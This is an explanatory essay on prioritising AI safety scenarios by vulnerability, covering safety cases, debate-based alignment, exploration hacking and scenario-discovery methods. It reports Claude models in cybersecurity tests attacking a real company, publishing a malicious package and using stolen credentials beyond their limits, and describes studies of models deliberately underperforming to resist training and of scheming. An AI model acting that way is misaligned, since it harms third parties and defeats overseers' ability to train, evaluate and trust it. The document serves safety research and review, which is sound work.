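# Choosing safety scenarios by vulnerability rather than probability

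## Two ways to choose the scenarios a safety plan prepares for

People who plan for the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI) have to prepare for futures that nobody can foresee in detail. AI systems may improve slowly or quickly, governments may or may not cooperate, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. Planners usually deal with this by writing scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future could go, and testing their plans against them. No company, agency or research group has the staff and money to prepare equally for every scenario, so planners have to choose which ones to prioritize.

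Planners can choose scenarios by probability and prepare for the most likely ones. They can also choose by vulnerability and prepare for the scenarios their present plan would handle worst, even those that will probably never happen. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, chooses by probability. It calls for plans that branch out over many possible futures, and ranks the earliest branches as the most important because they are the most probable.

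Vulnerability is easiest to see where a plan comes with a written argument for why it should work. Engineers in dangerous industries have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. AI developers have started to borrow the method, but it doesn't fit AI easily. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Generative AI systems lack all three. Their behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and their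 risks shift when a developer trains them further or connects them to new software. A safety case for an AI system can therefore be sound in the setting it was written for and fail in a slightly different one.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two ways of choosing can differ. Suppose planners recognise three scenarios, A, B and C, exactly one of which will occur. These could be three speeds of AI progress, for example, or three routes by which an intruder might reach a model. The planners have estimated how likely each scenario is, and how likely the present plan is to fail if it occurs. They can fund only one of three projects. Each project lowers the chance of failure in a different scenario and has no effect in the other two.

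| Scenario | Probability | Chance that the present plan fails | Contribution to expected loss | Chance of failure after the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2% | 0.014 | 1% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.050 | 15% |
| C | 5% | 80% | 0.040 | 60% |

Scenario A is the most likely and the plan is most vulnerable in C, but B contributes most to the expected loss. The expected loss is the loss in each scenario multiplied by its probability, added up over all scenarios. If every failure counts as a loss of 1, A contributes 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014, B contributes 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050, and C contributes 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040. The total is 0.104, so the plan has a 10.4% chance of failing. Almost half of that comes from B, and less than a seventh comes from A.

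Choosing which project to fund also requires knowing each project's marginal value, meaning how much it would reduce the 0.104, because money may do little to reduce even a large source of loss. The choice also depends on the assumption that all failures are equally bad. If a failure in C did ten times the damage of a failure in B, C would contribute 0.40, far more than everything else combined.

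Risk analysts have treated likelihood and consequences separately for decades. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, divided risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the full list of answers, scenario by scenario, and hazard as the same list without the probabilities. Their example was the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone, though crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one. Vulnerability is closely related to hazard, but it is a property of the boat rather than the ocean.

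Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the popular formula that risk is probability times consequence. They argued that multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. The table shows a mild case of this. The products for B and C are close, at 0.050 and 0.040, so a planner who saw only those numbers would miss that the plan usually works in B and usually fails in C. Kaplan and Garrick also addressed the problem of incomplete lists. Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety had said that they worried less about the scenarios on its list than about those the researchers had never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. The table has no such row, and its probabilities already add up to 100%, which leaves no room for scenarios the planners haven't thought of.

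The probability column is also the easiest one to dispute. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are. Robert Lempert, who researches such decisions, extends the term to disagreement over how actions lead to consequences, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends it further, to disagreement over how to value the outcomes. In the table, moving two percentage points of probability from A to C makes C the largest source of expected loss, at 0.056 against B's 0.050. If one expert puts C at 1% and another at 20%, and A's probability changes to compensate, C's expected loss ranges from 0.008, the smallest of the three, to 0.160, more than three times B's.

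RAND's researchers respond by distrusting what RAND calls "predict-then-act" planning, in which analysts settle on a forecast and then find the best plan for it. They prefer to start with a proposed plan, look for the conditions under which it does badly, and revise it. Kaplan and Garrick would have disagreed with part of this. For them a probability measures a state of knowledge, and anyone can put a number on that state by comparing it with a lottery. Calling an event 63.2% likely means being as confident of it as of drawing one of the first 632 coupons from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. They think that having too little data is a reason to use probability, not a reason to avoid it. Their argument is reasonable for a single decision-maker, who can always give a number when pressed, but it helps a committee much less when its members have already answered 1% and 20%.

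The failure chances in the table are also estimates and can be wrong. But a developer can sometimes stage something like scenario C in a test and count how often the plan fails, without predicting whether C will happen. This is a practical reason to start from vulnerability when forecasts are poor, provided the staged scenario resembles the real one.

Actual scenario lists for AI are less tidy than the table. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five futures that differ in how much political will there is for safety work. (The letters are unrelated to those in the table.) In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for that work, and the estimated risk that AI systems take control from humans is 7%. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the estimate is 75%. Greenblatt considered both these risks and the probability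 of each future, and recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D. In Plan C, a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months over its competitors to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. The numbers are one researcher's judgment, but the recommendation resembles the result for B in the table in that most of the effort does not go to the future with the highest estimated risk.

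### Expecting a bad case and choosing to work on it

Planners can concentrate on bad scenarios without expecting them to happen. A planner who funds the project for scenario C may think C has only a 5% chance of happening. People often call such planners too pessimistic, but this complaint confuses the claim that things will go badly with the claim that effort should go to the cases in which they do.

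*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes the different reasons people have for assuming the worst. Near the end, Shlegeris presents two questions that Mary Phuong, another AI researcher, proposed separating. One begins "When should you believe things will go badly" and concerns what the future will be like. The other, "When should you focus your efforts on worlds where things go badly?", concerns which possible futures a person tries to change.

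Some of Shlegeris's reasons are reasons to believe that a bad outcome is likely. One is that somebody may be searching for it, as when an AI system with harmful aims looks for an action that its human checkers will miss. Another is that bad outcomes may simply be common. Shlegeris's example is AI training, which isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so the chance of getting one depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce. If half of the possible models were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Shlegeris admits to having confused these two arguments until just before writing the post, which suggests that they are easy to confuse.

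Other reasons on the list concern effort and do not depend on a pessimistic forecast. The clearest comes from cryptography, where the inventors of public-key encryption asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They assumed this without believing it, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, and because, if no such method existed, they would learn that they had to keep eavesdroppers out by other means.

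The cryptographer's argument is a good one when a solution to the hard case also works in the easier ones. That can't happen in the table, where the project for C is assumed to do nothing in A or B. Real projects fall between full carry-over and none. Before relying on the argument, a planner should ask whether a defence built for the worst scenario would also help in the milder ones.

Shlegeris also defends considering individually far-fetched mishaps, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI system's training data. He doubts that this will happen, but guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. The strength of this argument depends on how unlikely each mishap is. If a hundred independent mishaps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. At one in a million each, that chance falls to one in ten thousand, and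 the case for preparing for them all is much weaker.

People tend to reveal which claim they are making when someone objects that the scenario is unlikely. Someone who expects the bad case has to dispute the probability, while someone who has only chosen to work on it can concede the objection and argue about whether the work is worthwhile. One reviewer of Shlegeris's post complained that it listed such replies without identifying any deep difference between the arguments. That criticism is fair to much of the list, but Phuong's two questions do point to a difference that affects what evidence would settle the dispute.

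Readers can also mistake a hopeful plan for a forecast. A *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for an AI company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months and whose managers will make large sacrifices to reduce the danger. Its authors recommend the plan but say outright that they aren't predicting it, since they expect something much less reasonable to happen. They add that a takeover by AI systems is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan.

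### The most likely and the most dangerous enemy action

Military planners have faced this choice for much longer. An army cannot be strong everywhere, and its intelligence officers have to decide which enemy actions to present to the commander. In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), Abbot E. Smith described the strict older teaching that intelligence officers should list every consequential action the enemy was physically able to take, however improbable. Some held that the commander must then treat every action on the list as certain and prepare for them all. Smith found this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever done it.

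In his own estimates for senior policymakers, he left out what was trivial or very improbable. Britain could have conquered Iceland, for example, but no American estimate needed to discuss it. He made an exception for actions with extreme consequences. He thought a deliberate Soviet war against the United States was highly improbable, but that every estimate on the Soviet Union had to include it.

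Planning only for the most likely scenario has failed before. In December 1944 the German army attacked through the Ardennes, a region of hills, gorges and poor roads where the American line was thin. Allied analysts had noticed German reserves gathering but concluded that they would be used against the Allies' own advance further north. Thaden (1986), in *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield and Predictive Intelligence*, cites a memorandum that General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, wrote a week into the battle, saying he had heard that an attack through the Ardennes was possible but had not thought it probable. Thaden, a U.S. Army intelligence officer, argues that the mistake was planning as though the most likely action were the only one. He does not fault Eisenhower's judgment of the probability, because the evidence at the time did not make the Ardennes the most likely place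 for an attack. He noticed the same habit in his own day at the Army's staff college, where each exercise required students to work out the signs of only one enemy course of action.

Under current U.S. Army doctrine, set out in *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), the staff ranks the enemy's possible courses of action from most to least likely and separately marks the one most dangerous to its own side. Even when time is short, it must develop at least the most likely and the most dangerous. The commander approves a plan optimised against the most likely action, with contingency options in case the enemy does something else. The main plan therefore depends on probability and the reserve on danger, but the doctrine does not specify how large the reserve should be.

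The manual illustrates the point with a scene based on *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story about a British platoon guarding a river crossing in the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer lists for his commander the ways the platoon's inexperienced leader might place his 50 soldiers, from most to least likely. The least likely is hiding them in the riverbed, which would go against all British doctrine. The officer keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers' mission, and he asks for scouts to look at the riverbed and a nearby village. Scouting takes little effort, and the Boers need not redesign their attack around an unlikely defence if they can find out in time whether they face it.

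The Army labels an enemy action "most dangerous" based largely on how much it threatens the plan the friendly side has chosen, so a change of plan can move the label to a different action. To assign the label, a staff needs to know where its own plan would fail as well as what the enemy might do.

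## Finding the weakest steps in an AI safety case

AI developers who want to know where a plan would fail can start with its justification. A safety case puts that justification in writing, so reviewers can examine each step and look for those with the least support.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

AI safety cases often use a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". The writer starts with one claim about the whole system, for example that a model will not cause severe harm when a company's staff use it to write code. The writer then breaks this into smaller claims, and breaks those down again, until each one rests on evidence such as a test result, a mathematical proof or a survey of experts. The arguments are the reasons why the evidence or smaller claims are enough to support the claim above them.

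*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of link. An author can split a claim into parts, replace it with another claim that is easier to support, or explain why a piece of evidence supports it directly. Splitting and replacing usually need a side-claim, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an author replaces "this model cannot deceive its overseers" with "this model fails our five deception tests". Even if the tests are excellent, the argument now depends on the side-claim that they capture the kind of deception that matters.

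A defeater is a possible fact that would, if true, invalidate the evidence or make it insufficient. One defeater for the deception tests is that the model did badly on purpose. Listing this possibility does not mean claiming it happened, but the safety case should include what was done to rule it out or why it is not a concern. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater is listed, what it assumes and how much it could weaken the argument. These records matter most for dismissed defeaters, because a later reviewer can check whether the reasons for dismissing them still hold.

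Reviewers have reason to look for the weakest step in a safety case because it can limit confidence in the whole case. If the top claim depends on four smaller claims all being true, nobody can be more confident in it than in the least certain of the four. With three independent claims at 99% and one at 50%, confidence in the top claim is about 49%, and no work on the three strong claims can raise it above 50%. This limit doesn't apply when a case has separate arguments for the same conclusion. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws.

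### Reviewing a published case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They thought a model could do this only if it was as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. They cited tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

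In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for faults in DeepMind's safety case. They praised it as unusually explicit but found problems, starting with its top claim. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

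The reviewers' most useful finding concerned an untested premise in DeepMind's argument, that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind's team inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The team described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph asserting it. They then found two counter-examples in which nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

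These examples weaken the premise, but less than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were also accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a disastrous change, but not how often a model would succeed in making one deliberately.

To judge how strongly the test results supported each claim, the reviewers also considered whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Gemini's poor scores moderately supported the narrow claim that it did not reliably show expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They could not tell whether DeepMind intended the case as research or as grounds for a deployment decision, and held it to the stricter standard.

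Some of their working habits would suit any search for weak steps. They made individual assessments before discussing them as a group, so that they would not all settle on the same few concerns. They also wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true. The reviewer asks whether each one is true enough for the decision at hand.

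### Turning holes into research problems

A safety case can be useful before anyone can complete it. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described a method based on this idea in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025). The team takes a proposed way of making AI systems safe and sketches the safety case a developer would need if the proposal worked. It then turns the gaps in the evidence into research problems and looks for people to solve them, including mathematicians and computer scientists who have never worked on AI safety. The team reasoned that researchers otherwise drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to make progress on, and neglect others that the whole effort depends on.

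Buhl and colleagues wrote the team's first sketch, which concerns a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a human can judge a debate even when the question is too hard for them to answer alone. Debaters save the judge time by narrowing one disputed point until it is small enough to check. For instance, an argument about a long program might narrow to which version of a library it uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

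In the sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work, and sends back a research paper. The operators then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To show that this is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims.

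| Claim | What would support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The systems have learned to play the debate game well | Evidence that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | A way to rule out exploration hacking |
| The game rewards correct answers | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same answer as an exhaustive one, and reliable human judges | A full solution to obfuscated arguments, and evidence that judges' errors are small |
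| The systems behave the same way in deployment | Continued training while the systems are in use | Evidence that the developer has set this training up correctly |
| Being right most of the time is enough | Limits on how much harm a few errors could do | Worked-out arguments for two of the three kinds of harm considered |

The fourth claim depends on how many errors the agent makes. If it takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are wrong, it makes ten errors on average. That is reassuring if effective sabotage would take 200 bad actions, but alarming if it would take only five. Because the remaining errors might not be random, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as possible.

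"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" leaves an evidence box blank next to the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, and calls the claim "mostly a hunch". It leaves another blank where it needs a reason to think that small errors in the debate will not change the outcome. The paper concludes that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

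Writing the sketch also changed the team's priorities. One reader commented on the agenda that they did not expect debate to work but thought many of the research problems would be useful anyway. The team replied that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem than before.

### Obfuscated arguments

The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes how this happens in debates between people. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a mistake. The opponent is fairly sure there is a mistake but cannot locate it, because almost every step is correct. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 99.9% chance of finding no mistake. An honest argument passes the same check, so the judge cannot tell the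 two apart.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed different rules. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. These rules put a prover with an obfuscated argument at a disadvantage, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to its subclaims and the prover, which doesn't know where the flaw is either, cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

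Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game if it can find a suitable way of breaking up the problem, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The first result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable. If the estimator rates each step at 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion drops from 100% to about 37%. An honest prover that has only such a chain will lose. The second result does not need stability, so the new rules reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

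A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected theorem still closes only part of the gap. Nobody has shown that the questions an AI research agent would face usually have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues also point out that the new rules would not catch a debater who uses a word in different senses in different subclaims.

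The proofs concern debaters that play well, and the first of the four claims is that training produces such debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested this by training two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models standing in for the human judge. Instead of learning to reason truthfully, the systems either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size does not fully explain this, and that rewarding the right strategy does not guarantee that training will find it. Their experiment shows that this failure can occur, but models this small are a poor guide to what much more capable ones would learn.

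Some of the people behind the agenda have reached a similar view. In 2026, members of UK AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded a nonprofit called Resolution, which has since announced a $160 million grant. In its founding announcement, Resolution calls debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach the safe strategies that the theory describes. It plans to study the theory and the training together.

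### Exploration hacking

The first claim can also fail because of the model's own behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and training strengthens the ones that earn high rewards, so training cannot strengthen a response the model never tries. A model that understood this could avoid certain responses to keep training from changing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In some common training methods, the developer compares several attempts at the same task and adjusts the model towards the better ones. If the model makes the same attempt every time, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them.

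In a debate, a model might withhold good counter-arguments to keep humans from learning about them. Training would appear to finish normally, and the developer would wrongly conclude that both debaters were arguing as well as they could. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They list several ways to get this evidence but say that nobody knows how to do so reliably.

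UK AISI's list of open problems included training models to hack their exploration so that researchers could study the behaviour and test remedies. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) did this by training language models to underperform on selected kinds of task. They then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the hidden abilities, but the models resisted and continued to do well on other tasks. The behaviour was not hard to detect with monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched their actions, or with a test that added random noise to the models' internal parameters. Training on examples of good answers quickly restored the missing abilities.

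The study shows that exploration hacking is possible and that simple forms of it leave traces. It provides less evidence about whether a model would start doing it unprompted, which Jang and colleagues did not observe. They found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but mostly lacked a tendency to act on that reasoning. The monitors' success is also only partly reassuring, because the models they monitored had been trained to follow fixed strategies. A more capable model might hide its behavior better.

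### A weak argument is not a high chance of failure

A reviewer who finds a hole in a safety case has learned that its authors don't know something, but this doesn't establish that the system is dangerous. The system may be safe despite the hole, and a system can also be dangerous when its safety case has no hole.

Suppose a developer has tested one safeguard ten times without a failure and another 3,000 times with 300 failures. The second safeguard fails about 10% of the time, and more testing is unlikely to change that estimate much. The first might almost never fail, or it might fail much more often than the second, since a safeguard that fails 26% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing ten tests in a row. The developer has much less evidence about the first safeguard, but can't tell from these tests which one fails more often.

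A plan's vulnerability is therefore different from the quality of the evidence about it, and a blank box in a safety case reflects only the latter. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the two. They take no position on how likely AI systems are to develop harmful aims, and they say very little is known about how serious exploration hacking is, even though their whole case depends on preventing it. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the danger from current models may be small, but a developer making a safety case for a more capable model would still need evidence about that model.

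The opposite mistake is to feel safe because a risk is well documented. The safeguard that failed 300 times is well documented, and the evidence shows that it fails. Planners who rank problems by how little anyone knows about them will tend to overlook such dangers.

When a step is weak for lack of evidence, it usually makes sense to learn more before committing many resources to a defence. If a test that takes little effort shows that the risk is negligible, planners can move on. If the risk turns out to be large, they can compare it with other known risks. Exploration hacking is harder to deal with because no reliable test for it exists yet. That is a good reason to do research, but it doesn't help much in estimating the danger.

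### The criticism from safety engineers

Specialists in conventional safety assurance think that AI researchers look for weak steps in too small a part of the process. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases begin when the developer has finished the model and wants to release it. The developer tests the model, finds nothing seriously wrong and presents this as evidence that it is safe. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers rely on careful decisions throughout an aircraft's design and do not call it safe merely because the test planes did not crash. A reviewer who sees only the final tests is unlikely to find a mistake in the choice of training data or the model's design.

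Feakins, Habli and Morgan's other main complaint is that AI safety cases include too little work on hazards and risks. Safety engineers first list possible sources of harm and remove those they can. For the rest, they reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, then record the remaining risk and who has accepted it. AI safety cases tend to start instead from a short list of catastrophes, such as a model that deceives its developers or helps someone build a weapon. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask how this approach would treat a model with a badly specified goal, and whether the flaw would count as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. They warn that a safety case without the engineers' groundwork can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what its authors already believed.

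The reviewers of DeepMind's case reached similar conclusions. They found no published hazard analysis supporting the case, and objected that DeepMind had listed its own defeaters without estimating the risks they posed or explaining why those risks were acceptable. Their agreement is not entirely independent support, because the review team also included specialists in safety assurance.

Buhl and colleagues had already published part of an answer to the critics. They presented their sketch, whose details are hypothetical, as a way to find missing evidence, not as grounds for releasing a real system. The complaint about late testing also applies less to their work than to most, because their argument rests mainly on how the developer trains the system and requires that training to continue while the system is in use. The criticism of hazard analysis is harder to answer. The sketch covers three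 ways the agent could do harm, and the evidence that there are no others is a threat-modelling exercise that a future developer would have to carry out.

### An assumption that proved false

Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that one of its basic assumptions about testing was wrong. Before it releases a model, it tests how good the model is at hacking, and it switches off the usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the model can really do. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

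Irregular, an outside partner, built the tests, in which Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Claude used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.

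In a safety case, the claim that "the test environment has no internet connection" would need evidence. The only support for it was an understanding between two companies. A reviewer could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine, without estimating how likely a misconfiguration was. Past experience would have been a poor guide, since only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The weak step is easier to spot in hindsight, though. Companies rely on many unchecked assumptions that turn out to be true, and these go unreported.

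The July report relied on a questionable assumption, that Claude's written reasoning showed what it believed. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because that reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic revised this view in its September 2026 alignment assessment, which also covered a fourth incident that the first search had missed. Investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the original test and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the proof was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs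 based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But isolation would not have made the model less reckless, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports a separate incident which confirms that isolation was not the only issue. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by UK AISI, whose staff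 had deliberately given it internet access.

Buhl and colleagues make a similar assumption in the debate sketch. Their research agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, which they assume the developer has made secure enough. They list three kinds of harm (the agent's escape, the export of malicious code and research sabotage) but develop the argument only for research sabotage. Securing the datacentre is not among the five areas they single out for further research. After the Anthropic incidents, a reviewer would have good reason to ask for evidence that the datacentre is also secure.

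## Searching by computer for the futures in which a plan fails

Checking one assumption could have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Checking assumptions one at a time works less well when a plan can survive any single problem but fails when several coincide. Six uncertain factors with ten possible values each make a million combinations, too many for a reviewer to think through. A computer can simulate the plan under a large sample of them and record which ones make it fail.

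Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, built a planning method around such simulations and called it robust decision making (RDM). Robert Lempert and three colleagues set it out in 2006 in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, using pollution control over the twenty-first century as their example. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe the method as running predict-then-act planning "backward", from a plan to the futures that would defeat it. The plan is often the one already in force. The people involved don't have to agree on a forecast first, which Lempert and colleagues think avoids two common problems. Some groups argue about projections and never reach a decision, while others trust a projection and choose a plan that fails when the projection is wrong.

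### The steps of an analysis

*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) lays out five steps for an RDM analysis, the first of which is to frame the decision. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, describe a common checklist for this step. Planners write down what they are uncertain about, what they can change, how they will measure success, and how these things affect one another. The last item is usually a simulation model.

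In the second step, analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time combining one plan with one set of assumptions about the future. Lempert and colleagues use the runs to work out what would follow if certain assumptions were true, not to predict what will happen, so the model is useful even when nobody knows which assumptions are right.

The third step is vulnerability analysis. The analysts mark each run as a success or a failure, then search for conditions that the failures share. This search, called scenario discovery, produces a short description such as "the plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth and imports shrink". In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (2013), Lempert reserves the word "scenario" for descriptions of this kind. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers futures in which the plan works.

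In the fourth step, the planners compare possible changes to the plan and decide whether the extra protection is worth the cost. In the fifth, they add new plans or new futures and start again, since a revised plan may fail under different conditions from the original.

### Shrinking a box around the failures

Analysts most often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, for the search in the third step. Suppose a model has six uncertain inputs, and the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. Each run is a point in a space with six dimensions, one for each input. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the points. It then compares twelve possible cuts, each of which would remove a thin slice from the top or bottom of the box in one dimension, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining points.

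Analysts choose how thick the slices are. If each slice is 10% of the remaining runs, the first cut removes 100. If only two of those were failures, the box is left with 198 failures among 900 runs, and its failure rate rises from 20% to 22%. After about sixteen cuts, roughly 180 runs remain.

Coverage and density measure how well a box describes the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. If a box of 180 runs holds 150 of the 200 failures, its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or 83%. The 820 runs outside the box include the other 50 failures, a failure rate of about 6%. Machine-learning researchers call these measures recall and precision, respectively.

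Making a box smaller tends to raise its density and lower its coverage, so PRIM reports the whole series of boxes and the user chooses one. People also prefer boxes that restrict few inputs, because these are easier to understand. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software package, shows how these aims can conflict. Of its 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest. The first box PRIM finds contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%. But it leaves out the other 44 cases of interest, and a planner would have to track six conditions at once to know whether the future was heading into it.

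A box describes some sets of failures poorly. If a plan fails whenever demand exceeds supply, the line between success and failure is diagonal, so a box with sides parallel to the axes will either miss some failures or include many successes. Researchers have developed versions of PRIM that tilt the box, but a tilted box sets limits on combinations of inputs, which are harder to explain to a committee than a limit on rainfall alone.

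*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) showed that chance can also strongly affect a box when analysts have only a few runs. PRIM evaluates each slice by the failure rate among the runs in it. If the true rate is μ and the slice contains n runs, the standard error of that estimate is √(μ(1−μ)/n). In a study with 200 runs, a 10% slice contains 20 runs at first. With a true failure rate of 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. After ten cuts, the box is down to about 70 runs and the next slice contains seven. The standard error is then about 19 points, so PRIM can easily cut in the wrong place.

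Arzamasov's remedy is to train a second, much faster model on the original runs, use it to predict the outcomes of many more runs, and give those predictions to PRIM. In tests on an electricity grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. The resulting box is only as good as the faster model's predictions, but analysts often have no alternative when each run takes hours.

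### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a part of southern California that was changing quickly from farmland to towns. It served about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. In 2005 it adopted a long-range plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess it.

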